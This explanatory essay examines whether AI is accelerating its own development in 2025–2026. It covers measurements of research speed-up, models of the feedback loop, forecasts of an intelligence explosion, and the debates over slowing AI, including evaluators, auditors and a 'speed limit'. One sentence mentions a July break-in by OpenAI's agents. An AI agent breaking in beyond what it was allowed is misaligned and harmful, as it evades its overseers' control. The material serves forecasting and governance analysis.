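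A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, seemed to say something different. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He was using the term in its loosest sense, to mean that AI helps to build its successors. His remark is also weaker evidence than an index that the company has tracked over time.

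Both statements could still be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year just to keep up the same pace. Suppose that each year a given improvement takes 40% more effort, and that AI makes the staff 40% more productive. AI would then be a major factor in the year's gains, but the index would rise at the same rate as before. Without AI, it would have risen more slowly. A laboratory can therefore get a great deal of help from AI while the index rises steadily and the feedback is still too weak to make progress run away.

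Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also differ less than their headline results suggest. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow for the company, and METR's estimate across all developers was only 1.4. A speed-up of that size would be hard to detect in one company's index over a few months, especially if the company measured it before its newest models had been in use for long. But the difference may be real. Anthropic's researchers may have better coding agents or give them more of the work, and the two companies' figures on supervision are too different in kind to settle this.

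### Tests of research skill

If AI only runs experiments that people have designed, research can go no faster than people can come up with good ones. Researchers have therefore run several tests of whether AI can choose what to do next.

AI is already far ahead of people at one narrow kind of experiment. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. But Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth achieving.

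Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in another experiment, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

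Favaro and Clark also reported a test of everyday judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It picked Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time by April 2026. The improvement is more informative than the scores themselves, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people had chosen badly, so even 64% doesn't show that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall. Claude may also have favoured answers that sound like its own.

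In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* compared AI with people more directly, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate judgement from coding, the same coding agent ran every experiment, and the model only designed the experiments and drew conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by the 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and that trend implies that they matched the best human attempts about four months before Opus 5.5.

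If that result holds for real research, it affects the earlier cost comparison more than any fall in token prices could. An AI researcher who needed 2.3 times less compute would spend about $3,900 a day on experiments instead of $9,000. Replacing a human researcher would then save around 60% of the total cost instead of 14%. Needing less compute would also help companies get around a chip shortage, at least for a while. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a company's largest experiments can take weeks and depend on years of knowledge about its own systems, which recruited experts wouldn't have either.

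The "shadow evaluations" of August 2026 point the other way, because authors rejected the AI-written papers. Writing a paper is a harder test than designing a single experiment, since it also requires picking a worthwhile question, running the right checks, noticing when a result is wrong and claiming no more than the evidence supports. If a paper takes ten steps and AI gets each one right 90% of the time, only about 35% of its papers will be sound throughout, even though AI would do very well on a test of any single step. People who work alongside AI can catch mistakes before they spread. This would explain how AI could design an experiment better than experts, speed up a laboratory that uses it as an assistant, and still produce papers that experts reject.

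The gap could close quickly if unreliability is the main problem. If AI got each step right 99% of the time, about 90% of the papers would be sound, so modest improvements could let AI do whole projects alone. Progress would be slower if authors reject the papers mostly because AI chooses uninteresting questions, since nobody can automatically check whether a question is interesting.

Companies could learn much more about their own speed-up without asking anyone to give up AI, the requirement that made METR's second trial fail. They could give randomly chosen research teams the newest internal model a month later than the others and compare what each team contributes to the next model. If the difference grew with each new model, that would be direct evidence that the feedback was getting stronger.

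## Forecasts of what follows full automation, 2025 to 2026

Many people accept METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They still disagree about what would happen if AI did all the research, partly because very different futures can look alike at the start. Suppose software quality doubles every four months today, and full automation cuts the next doubling to one month. The table shows four paths from there.

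| Path after automation | Doublings after 3 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-off gain: each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, until the old pace returns | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Steady faster growth: every doubling takes a month | 3 | 12 | 24 |
| Burst: each doubling takes 20% less time, until software reaches a limit 20 doublings away | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Sustained acceleration: the same, but with no limit | 4 | infinitely many | infinitely many |

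After three months the paths are at most two doublings apart. After a year, software has improved 64-fold on the first path and about a millionfold on the third, compared with eightfold without automation. The last row is impossible, because infinitely many doublings would fit into the first five months. Real acceleration must eventually give way to one of the other paths, so the practical question is how much software improves before then.

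No company has fully automated its research, so forecasters have to measure the feedback in today's partly automated research and then make assumptions about how it will change.

### Three links in a loop

Cunningham and colleagues divide the feedback into three links. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models add to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the three elasticities. Acceleration sustains itself if that product is above 1, so one very weak link can prevent this even if the other two are strong.

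The first link is the same as r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year.

For the second link, they measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, doubling training compute added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

These two values determine how strong the third link has to be. When r is 1, keeping up the pace of progress requires research effort to double each time algorithms get twice as efficient. A 4.5-point improvement in the model therefore has to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scored one point higher, would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

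Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has actually raised engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped its engineers. Anthropic's staff later said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort by only about half, and progress fades unless the company adds more people or chips.

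The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may add more per point. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's writers call the third link the most uncertain. Productivity studies usually compare people with and without AI, while this link depends on the difference between one model and a slightly better one. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on that difference.

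The first link is also less certain than a value of 1 makes it look, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ a lot, and each implies a different threshold.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Extra research effort needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3× | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 14% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

If a point is worth 9%, the highest estimate, acceleration was already self-sustaining when Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper. They concluded that it probably wasn't, but that conclusion depends on which estimate of past progress they use.

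A loop that starts above 1 may later fall below it. Suppose AI is good at making kernels run faster and bad at everything else. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's theoretical power, AI can at most double its speed, and no further progress can come from that kernel. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and they think AI's abilities are very likely to be uneven in some way like this. Progress would then follow something like the third path in the opening table, with a limit that may be quite close.

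The software loop also doesn't need to reach 1 alone, because the slower loop through revenue and chips adds to the total.

### Naam's argument that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam (2026) used this model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* to argue that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam, a science fiction author and technology forecaster who predicted the fall in solar power prices early, is usually an optimist about technology. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly, but without a sudden jump to superintelligence anytime soon.

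If the loop is five to ten times too weak, the product of the three links is between 0.1 and 0.2. The model gives exactly this range when running AI agents accounts for a tenth of research spending. The steps are:

1. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a company divides its budget sensibly. If agents are a tenth of its spending, 1% more agents then adds about 0.1% to research effort.
2. Older research on trading training for inference suggests that one more point of capability is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more agents.
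3. One point therefore adds between 1.5% and 3% to research effort, when the threshold is 15%.

The claim is easy to test because agents' share of spending has been changing fast. At customers' prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $600 worth of agents a day in late August and $2,400 in October. If salary is $2,000 a day and compute is $9,000, as the earlier cost comparison assumed, agents' share of the total rose from about 5% to 18%. By the same method, the loop was 10 to 20 times too weak to reach the threshold in August and three to six times too weak in October. For the top 10% of researchers by agent use, who use at least $23,000 worth a day, agents account for at least two-thirds of the cost and the loop is close to the threshold.

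That result is less alarming than it looks. The $9,000 is Anthropic's figure, not OpenAI's, and researchers who don't pay for their own agents may use them on things that aren't worth the money. Also, if research effort grows much faster but algorithmic progress doesn't, r is below 1, which weakens the first link.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute when the question was about compute, and 40% of the team when it was about staff. Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that losing that much compute would slow research by about 15%, and losing that many people by about 25%. So these researchers valued the agents roughly as much as a 17% to 32% increase in research speed. This supports Naam, since it is well below the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

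Even METR's result fits his conclusion fairly well. If AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, and models improved by at least 16 points over the same period, each point added at most 3.4% to the pace. The loop would then be nearly five times too weak. This is again an average, and the latest models may have added more.

Naam's claim in September that progress showed no sign of accelerating has held up less well, at least for Anthropic. According to Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), some sceptics reply that the company's spending on compute has been growing even faster than its models' capabilities. But METR had already ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the change in pace.

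In October, Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* collected experiments in which extra agents solved problems sooner but did much less to help solve harder ones. If this is generally true, millions of AI researchers would add far less than is assumed in most models of an intelligence explosion. But a large swarm of OpenAI's agents had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. This shows that swarms can solve very hard problems, but not that a smaller swarm would have failed.

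His November essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with work inside OpenAI. He found that the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. OpenAI's own figures look better if the standard is lower than 80%. Agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents are improving quickly at long tasks, but they are still far from reliable enough to do them unsupervised.

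Naam was probably right that the loop was too weak in autumn 2026, but "not anytime soon" is harder to justify. A loop five times too weak would reach the threshold after its strength doubled just over twice, and one ten times too weak after a little over three doublings. If its strength doubles every year, that takes two to three and a half years, and the jump in spending on agents suggests it could happen sooner.

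### The time between rounds

Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A thousand rounds take about seven and a half years, ten thousand take nearly ten, and the total grows without limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's halving series, infinitely many fit into two years. Adding the same small amount in each round would then be enough for infinite growth.

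A rising growth rate is not evidence that growth will become infinite. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would rise about 310-fold in a year but never become infinite in a finite time. Ord adds that no finite record of growth could show whether growth will do so, because that depends on what happens in all the later rounds.

An AI system can already rewrite its scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Trying out a better way of training a model takes months, and developing a replacement for today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fastest improvement loops to use up their gains quickly if nothing else about the system changes. A useful round of improvement would then still take some minimum time, even with AI doing all the work.

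Ord therefore thinks an explosion would probably go through three phases. Growth would speed up while AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, continue at a high but steady rate once they can't get any shorter, and level off as AI approaches a ceiling. The ceiling might be well below the greatest possible intelligence. The best possible neural network may be far worse than a design nobody has thought of, and some subjects may have too little data for AI to learn them well.

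The results in the opening table depend heavily on how short a round can be. If each doubling takes one round and a round takes at least a week, the burst is still an intelligence explosion, but it reaches its limit in about seven months instead of five. If the minimum is a month, the burst becomes steady growth and takes 20 months.

Ord also warns that METR's time horizon could go to infinity if an AI system became perfectly reliable at the kind of task in the test. The system might still be bad at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas.

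### How fast and how big

Forethought's forecasts start from the moment when AI can do all AI research, and don't estimate when that will be. In their 2025 paper on how quick and big a software explosion would be, Davidson and Houlden ran simulations that varied three things: how much software progress speeds up at the moment of automation, the value of r, and the distance to the limits of software. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both more compute and better software.

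Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes a more dramatic figure from Davidson, a possible thousandfold leap in capabilities in a single year. If that means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, it is less extreme than it sounds, because it equals two and a half to three years of growth at the recent rate. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms have been getting about three times more efficient each year, so effective compute has been growing 12- to 15-fold a year.

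Transformer also cites interviews in which AI researchers expected automation to speed up progress by a factor of two to 20. A year's progress would take six months at the low end, which is arguably too slow to count as an intelligence explosion, and less than three weeks at the high end.

### Forecasts with dates

The best-known dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*.

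AI Futures Project's later forecasts start with the automated coder, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group estimated how long a METR time horizon such a system would need, and how much effective compute it would take to reach that horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the group's dates only slightly earlier.

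The November 2026 update changed much more. All its authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research completely, to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026). The group calculated that if METR was right, AI's speedup of research was about five months ahead of the original scenario.

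Moving a forecast by three years because of one study may be reasonable. METR had data that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to benchmarks speeding up as they did. But the date moved this far on a central estimate of a twofold speed-up, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3, so the date could easily move back. thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting. Since most of these forecasters changed their minds after reading the same study, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

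In May 2026, Jack Clark forecast a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be a system that "could autonomously build its own successor", as Cunningham and colleagues quote him. The successor might be only a little better than the system that built it.

In August 2025, METR collected forecasts about pace. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. The experts' forecast is compatible with Clark's. If the pace can triple only after full automation, the two forecasts together imply about a one in three chance that tripling follows automation. But they were made nine months apart, and many people became more confident about AI research in between.

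In another survey from 2025, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called it a "severe and urgent" risk, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). The survey shows that these experts take the idea seriously, but not how likely they think it is, because even someone who puts the chance at 5% could agree that it "could" happen. A sample of 25 is also weak evidence of what the whole field thinks.

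### What the forecasters disagree about

Much of the disagreement about dates is over how well AI's success on benchmarks carries over to real research. The AI Futures Project mostly extrapolates from benchmarks and from METR's measurement, which is itself based on benchmarks. Naam extrapolates from work inside companies, where agents still fail often.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Patel expects this because AI research resembles mathematics. In both, AI can check many answers and practise thousands of times. In mathematics, AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving famous open problems in about three years. The comparison fits speeding up code better than choosing large experiments, which can take months to check.

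Patel also calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do about 50 times as much work in a week. Under Greenblatt's rule, making every researcher 50 times as fast with the same chips would speed research up about 8.6-fold, which would still fit a year's progress into six weeks. This estimate assumes the rule holds far outside the range where anyone has tested it.

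What happens after automation depends more on r. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Each unit of progress has also required more resources over time. Forethought thinks AI will probably outpace this increase for a while, and its forecast of how much progress follows depends heavily on how far software is from its limits.

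Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the focus on research. Besiroglu told Patel in the interview *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025) that calling the change an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. Both expected explosive economic growth in 2045 or later, without an intelligence explosion. AI has since improved much faster than that date suggests, but their argument doesn't depend on the date. If progress needs many parts of the economy to improve together, even a company with perfect AI researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to catch up.

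## Whether AI development can be slowed, 2023 to 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. Vinge thought in 1993 that competition would defeat any attempt to slow it down, while Chalmers thought deliberate prevention was among the most likely things to stop an intelligence explosion. Attempts to slow AI down since 2023 now provide some evidence about both views.

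### The case that choice makes little difference

The strongest recent version of Vinge's view comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company whose goal is to automate every job in the economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely settled which technologies people will develop, and in what order. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which reaches the bottom despite any barriers in its way.

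Much of their evidence is about inventions that several people made at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Civilisations that had no contact also developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies.

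Barnett and colleagues argue that the restrictions on nuclear power and human cloning are weak evidence that AI can be slowed. Nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas do nearly the same job. Human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They think a better test is a technology that has no substitute and gives an advantage quickly, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them. Bans have also failed. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. America's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.

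The simultaneous inventions are good evidence that an invention rarely depends on one person, but they are weak evidence about bans, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. The comparison with Mexico is also evidence against the conclusion if the question is when a technology arrives. In 1519 the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. If separate civilisations can be centuries apart, the order of inventions may be fixed but their timing can vary greatly. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology but think the delay matters little in the end, which doesn't answer a question about the next three years.

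### Why competition matters

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe worked out when this kind of argument holds. He thought that people who say technology shapes society and people who say society shapes technology can both be right, because they look at different scales. People have many choices over short periods and in particular places, but they seem to have few over centuries and whole continents. For example, according to MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability*, refrigerators run on electric motors instead of burning gas because the electric power industry influenced what consumers bought. Lobbying helped decide the kind of refrigerator, but rich countries would probably have had refrigerators anyway.

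Dafoe also proposed a mechanism in which countries and firms that adopt a technology that makes them richer or stronger tend to beat those that don't, unless the others copy them to survive. Whether a technology spreads therefore depends on how fierce the competition is. For example, the rulers who unified Japan around 1600 had no serious rivals left, and Japanese gunmaking stagnated for two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan built a modern army within a few decades.

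On Dafoe's account, Barnett and colleagues are right as long as the competition lasts, and people who want a slowdown have to weaken it first. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, replied to Mechanize that people can also steer technology by developing some kinds of it before others. This would be less restrictive than a ban, since nobody would have to give up a technology for good.

### Technologies that people held back

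Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people often slow down valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. In the 1970s, biologists agreed to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different species until they had safety rules. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines for about three decades, even though the infection kills around 500,000 people a year.

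To slow down, AI companies would have to give up far more money than anyone gave up in most of the cases on this list. Between 1996 and 2023, American utilities opened just one new nuclear reactor. A large reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for $320 million a year at $40 each. But a gas plant can sell the same electricity, so utilities that didn't build a reactor lost only the difference in cost, and new reactors were often more expensive. Mechanize's explanation fits this case well.

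The argument works less well for genetically modified crops. Farmers elsewhere grow them on about 200 million hectares, while farmers in the European Union grow only one, a type of maize. The EU has turned down a profitable technology for more than 25 years while its competitors used it. But the profit was modest. Companies sell roughly $20 billion of genetically modified seed a year worldwide, while Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The EU also avoided much of the cost by importing genetically modified soya for animal feed.

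Editing the genes of human embryos might one day be very valuable. After He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done it, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But he had no industry to defend him, and any competitive advantage to China would have taken a generation to appear.

So nobody has yet given up a technology that was earning as much, as quickly, as AI. But a weakness of Mechanize's rule is that its defenders can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the technology people held back didn't offer a quick or overwhelming enough advantage.

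Restraint has worked better than Mechanize implies even for nuclear weapons, the hardest case. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and inspectors helped, and so did the difficulty of making enriched uranium and plutonium. Frontier AI has a similar bottleneck, because it needs huge numbers of chips that only a few factories can make. But nuclear restraint could succeed even with nine countries having the weapons, whereas a single AI company might be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

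Companies wouldn't have to give up AI to prevent an intelligence explosion. They could keep selling their models and only limit how they use the newest ones in their own research. They would give up much less than under any ban on AI, but the limit would restrict the activity they expect to put them ahead of their rivals.

### The race as a game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. Suppose two firms each choose whether to race or slow down. The table gives invented monthly profits for one of them, reduced to account for any risk of disaster.

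| How the firm sees racing | Both slow down | It races alone | Both race | It slows alone | Its best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe for itself | 8 | 10 | 4 | 2 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| Risky | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | Do what the rival does |
| Very dangerous | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma. Each firm earns 2 more by racing than by slowing down, whether or not its rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 4 each, although they would get 8 each if both slowed down.

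Under a shared rule, each firm would do better by slowing down if the expected penalty for racing were more than 2. If inspectors caught half of all cheating, the penalty for being caught would have to be above 4.

Inspection without penalties also helps, because a firm that discovers cheating can respond by racing too. Suppose the race will last another 12 months, and one firm cheats from the start. It earns 10 a month until its rival finds out and 4 a month afterwards, instead of a steady 8. The firm gains from cheating only if it stays secret for more than eight months. If the race will last only three months, the firm breaks even after two months of secrecy. Faster AI progress shortens the race, so inspectors have to detect cheating sooner. A firm could also wait and cheat just before the end, when its rival has no time to respond, so penalties matter most when a firm might be about to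 win.

In the second row, racing also endangers the firm that races, and neither firm wants to race alone. Each only needs to be sure that the other has slowed down, so good inspection solves the problem without penalties. Grace made the related point in 2022 that it is a mistake to call something an arms race if winning may kill the winner. Executives who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore be playing different games, even when they face the same rival.

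Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) that teams in their model took more risks when they knew how capable their rivals were. A team that knows it is nearly tied with a rival can gain a lot by skimping on safety. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a firm is following the rules without telling its competitors how capable its models are.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 essay

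The first big public attempt to slow AI development failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company announced a pause. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter missed most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed.

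Amodei later said that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, he argued, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has a point about laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to write laws and work out how to inspect data centres, neither of which requires a dangerous model.

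According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still held in January 2026 that slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. His company, Anthropic, had changed its position by June. Favaro and Clark wrote that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI building its own successor, "is not inevitable", and Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a way to pause AI worldwide.

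OpenAI followed within days, when Altman and his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in a post an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. They now expected AI to do a large part of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with people by March 2028, whereas the company had earlier promised a fully autonomous researcher. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that "Build an automated AI researcher" was still one of the three goals in the post.

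In July, employees from different companies then petitioned the American government to support an international system for slowing AI if that became necessary. In the petition, "Pacing the Frontier", they wrote that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". By August it had 1,376 signatures, at least a quarter of them anonymous, according to Deseret News (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

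On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. And the July break-in by OpenAI's agents convinced him that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, permanently.
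2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei called it the key to verifying everything else and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the game, this step provides inspection but no penalties. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models, and he expected progress to still feel fast.

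### Support and opposition

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed. Altman said that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", though Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, notes that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Hassabis called the essay the right path forward and tied it to his July proposal for an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown.

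The chip industry and the government opposed a slowdown. Huang, whose company sells the chips, dismissed the dangers as overblown. Trump called the whole thing "a hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

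Sacks's advice makes sense if racing is so dangerous that a firm should stop regardless of what its rivals do, as in the last row of the table. It doesn't help a firm that would slow down only if others did. A joint slowdown may also need legal permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. Altman had also worried that a slowdown might look like collusion or shut out smaller competitors.

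Critics also accused Amodei of protecting Anthropic's position. Sacks spoke of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that hold back newer rivals, and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. These complaints contradict each other, because the same rules can't both entrench the leading companies and bankrupt them. Entrenchment is more plausible, since a leading company has less to lose from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But self-interest doesn't make the warning false, and it could make an agreement easier to reach.

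On 29 September Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, Musk and Huang, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Under the accord, companies are to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing. None of the four measures limits how fast anyone may develop AI. If a limit is ever set, the auditors could be useful for checking that companies comply with it.

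### China

Most American objections to a slowdown are about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate. Amodei shares some of this worry. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing American models or training their own on those models' output, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

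A lead gives the leader some room to slow down. Suppose American companies are six months ahead, about as far as the best downloadable models, mostly Chinese, lagged at hacking tasks in October. If American companies halved their pace while Chinese companies kept theirs, China would catch up after a year. If Chinese companies also halved their pace, the lead would never shrink.

American chip rules could have roughly that effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since 19 November companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms, even when the data centres are outside China. Before that, Chinese laboratories could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. The Business Times (November 2026) reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year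 or more, if it loses this access completely.

But the measures that make it safer for America to slow down also give China less reason to cooperate. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of the global governance of AI. If China believes this, it will suspect that any limit on the pace of AI development is meant to keep it behind. The two governments have taken only one small joint step so far, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after Xi Jinping's state visit in September.

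### What companies had changed by December

OpenAI delayed some of its work. In August it stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold, while Meta was speeding up, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it paused the training and testing of its most capable model after further security problems, and later said the pause had hurt its competitive position. Altman also postponed selling OpenAI's shares to the public until at least 2027 on safety grounds. Anthropic went public in November and now also answers to public shareholders.

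On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed principles for a law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait and said it might lengthen it.

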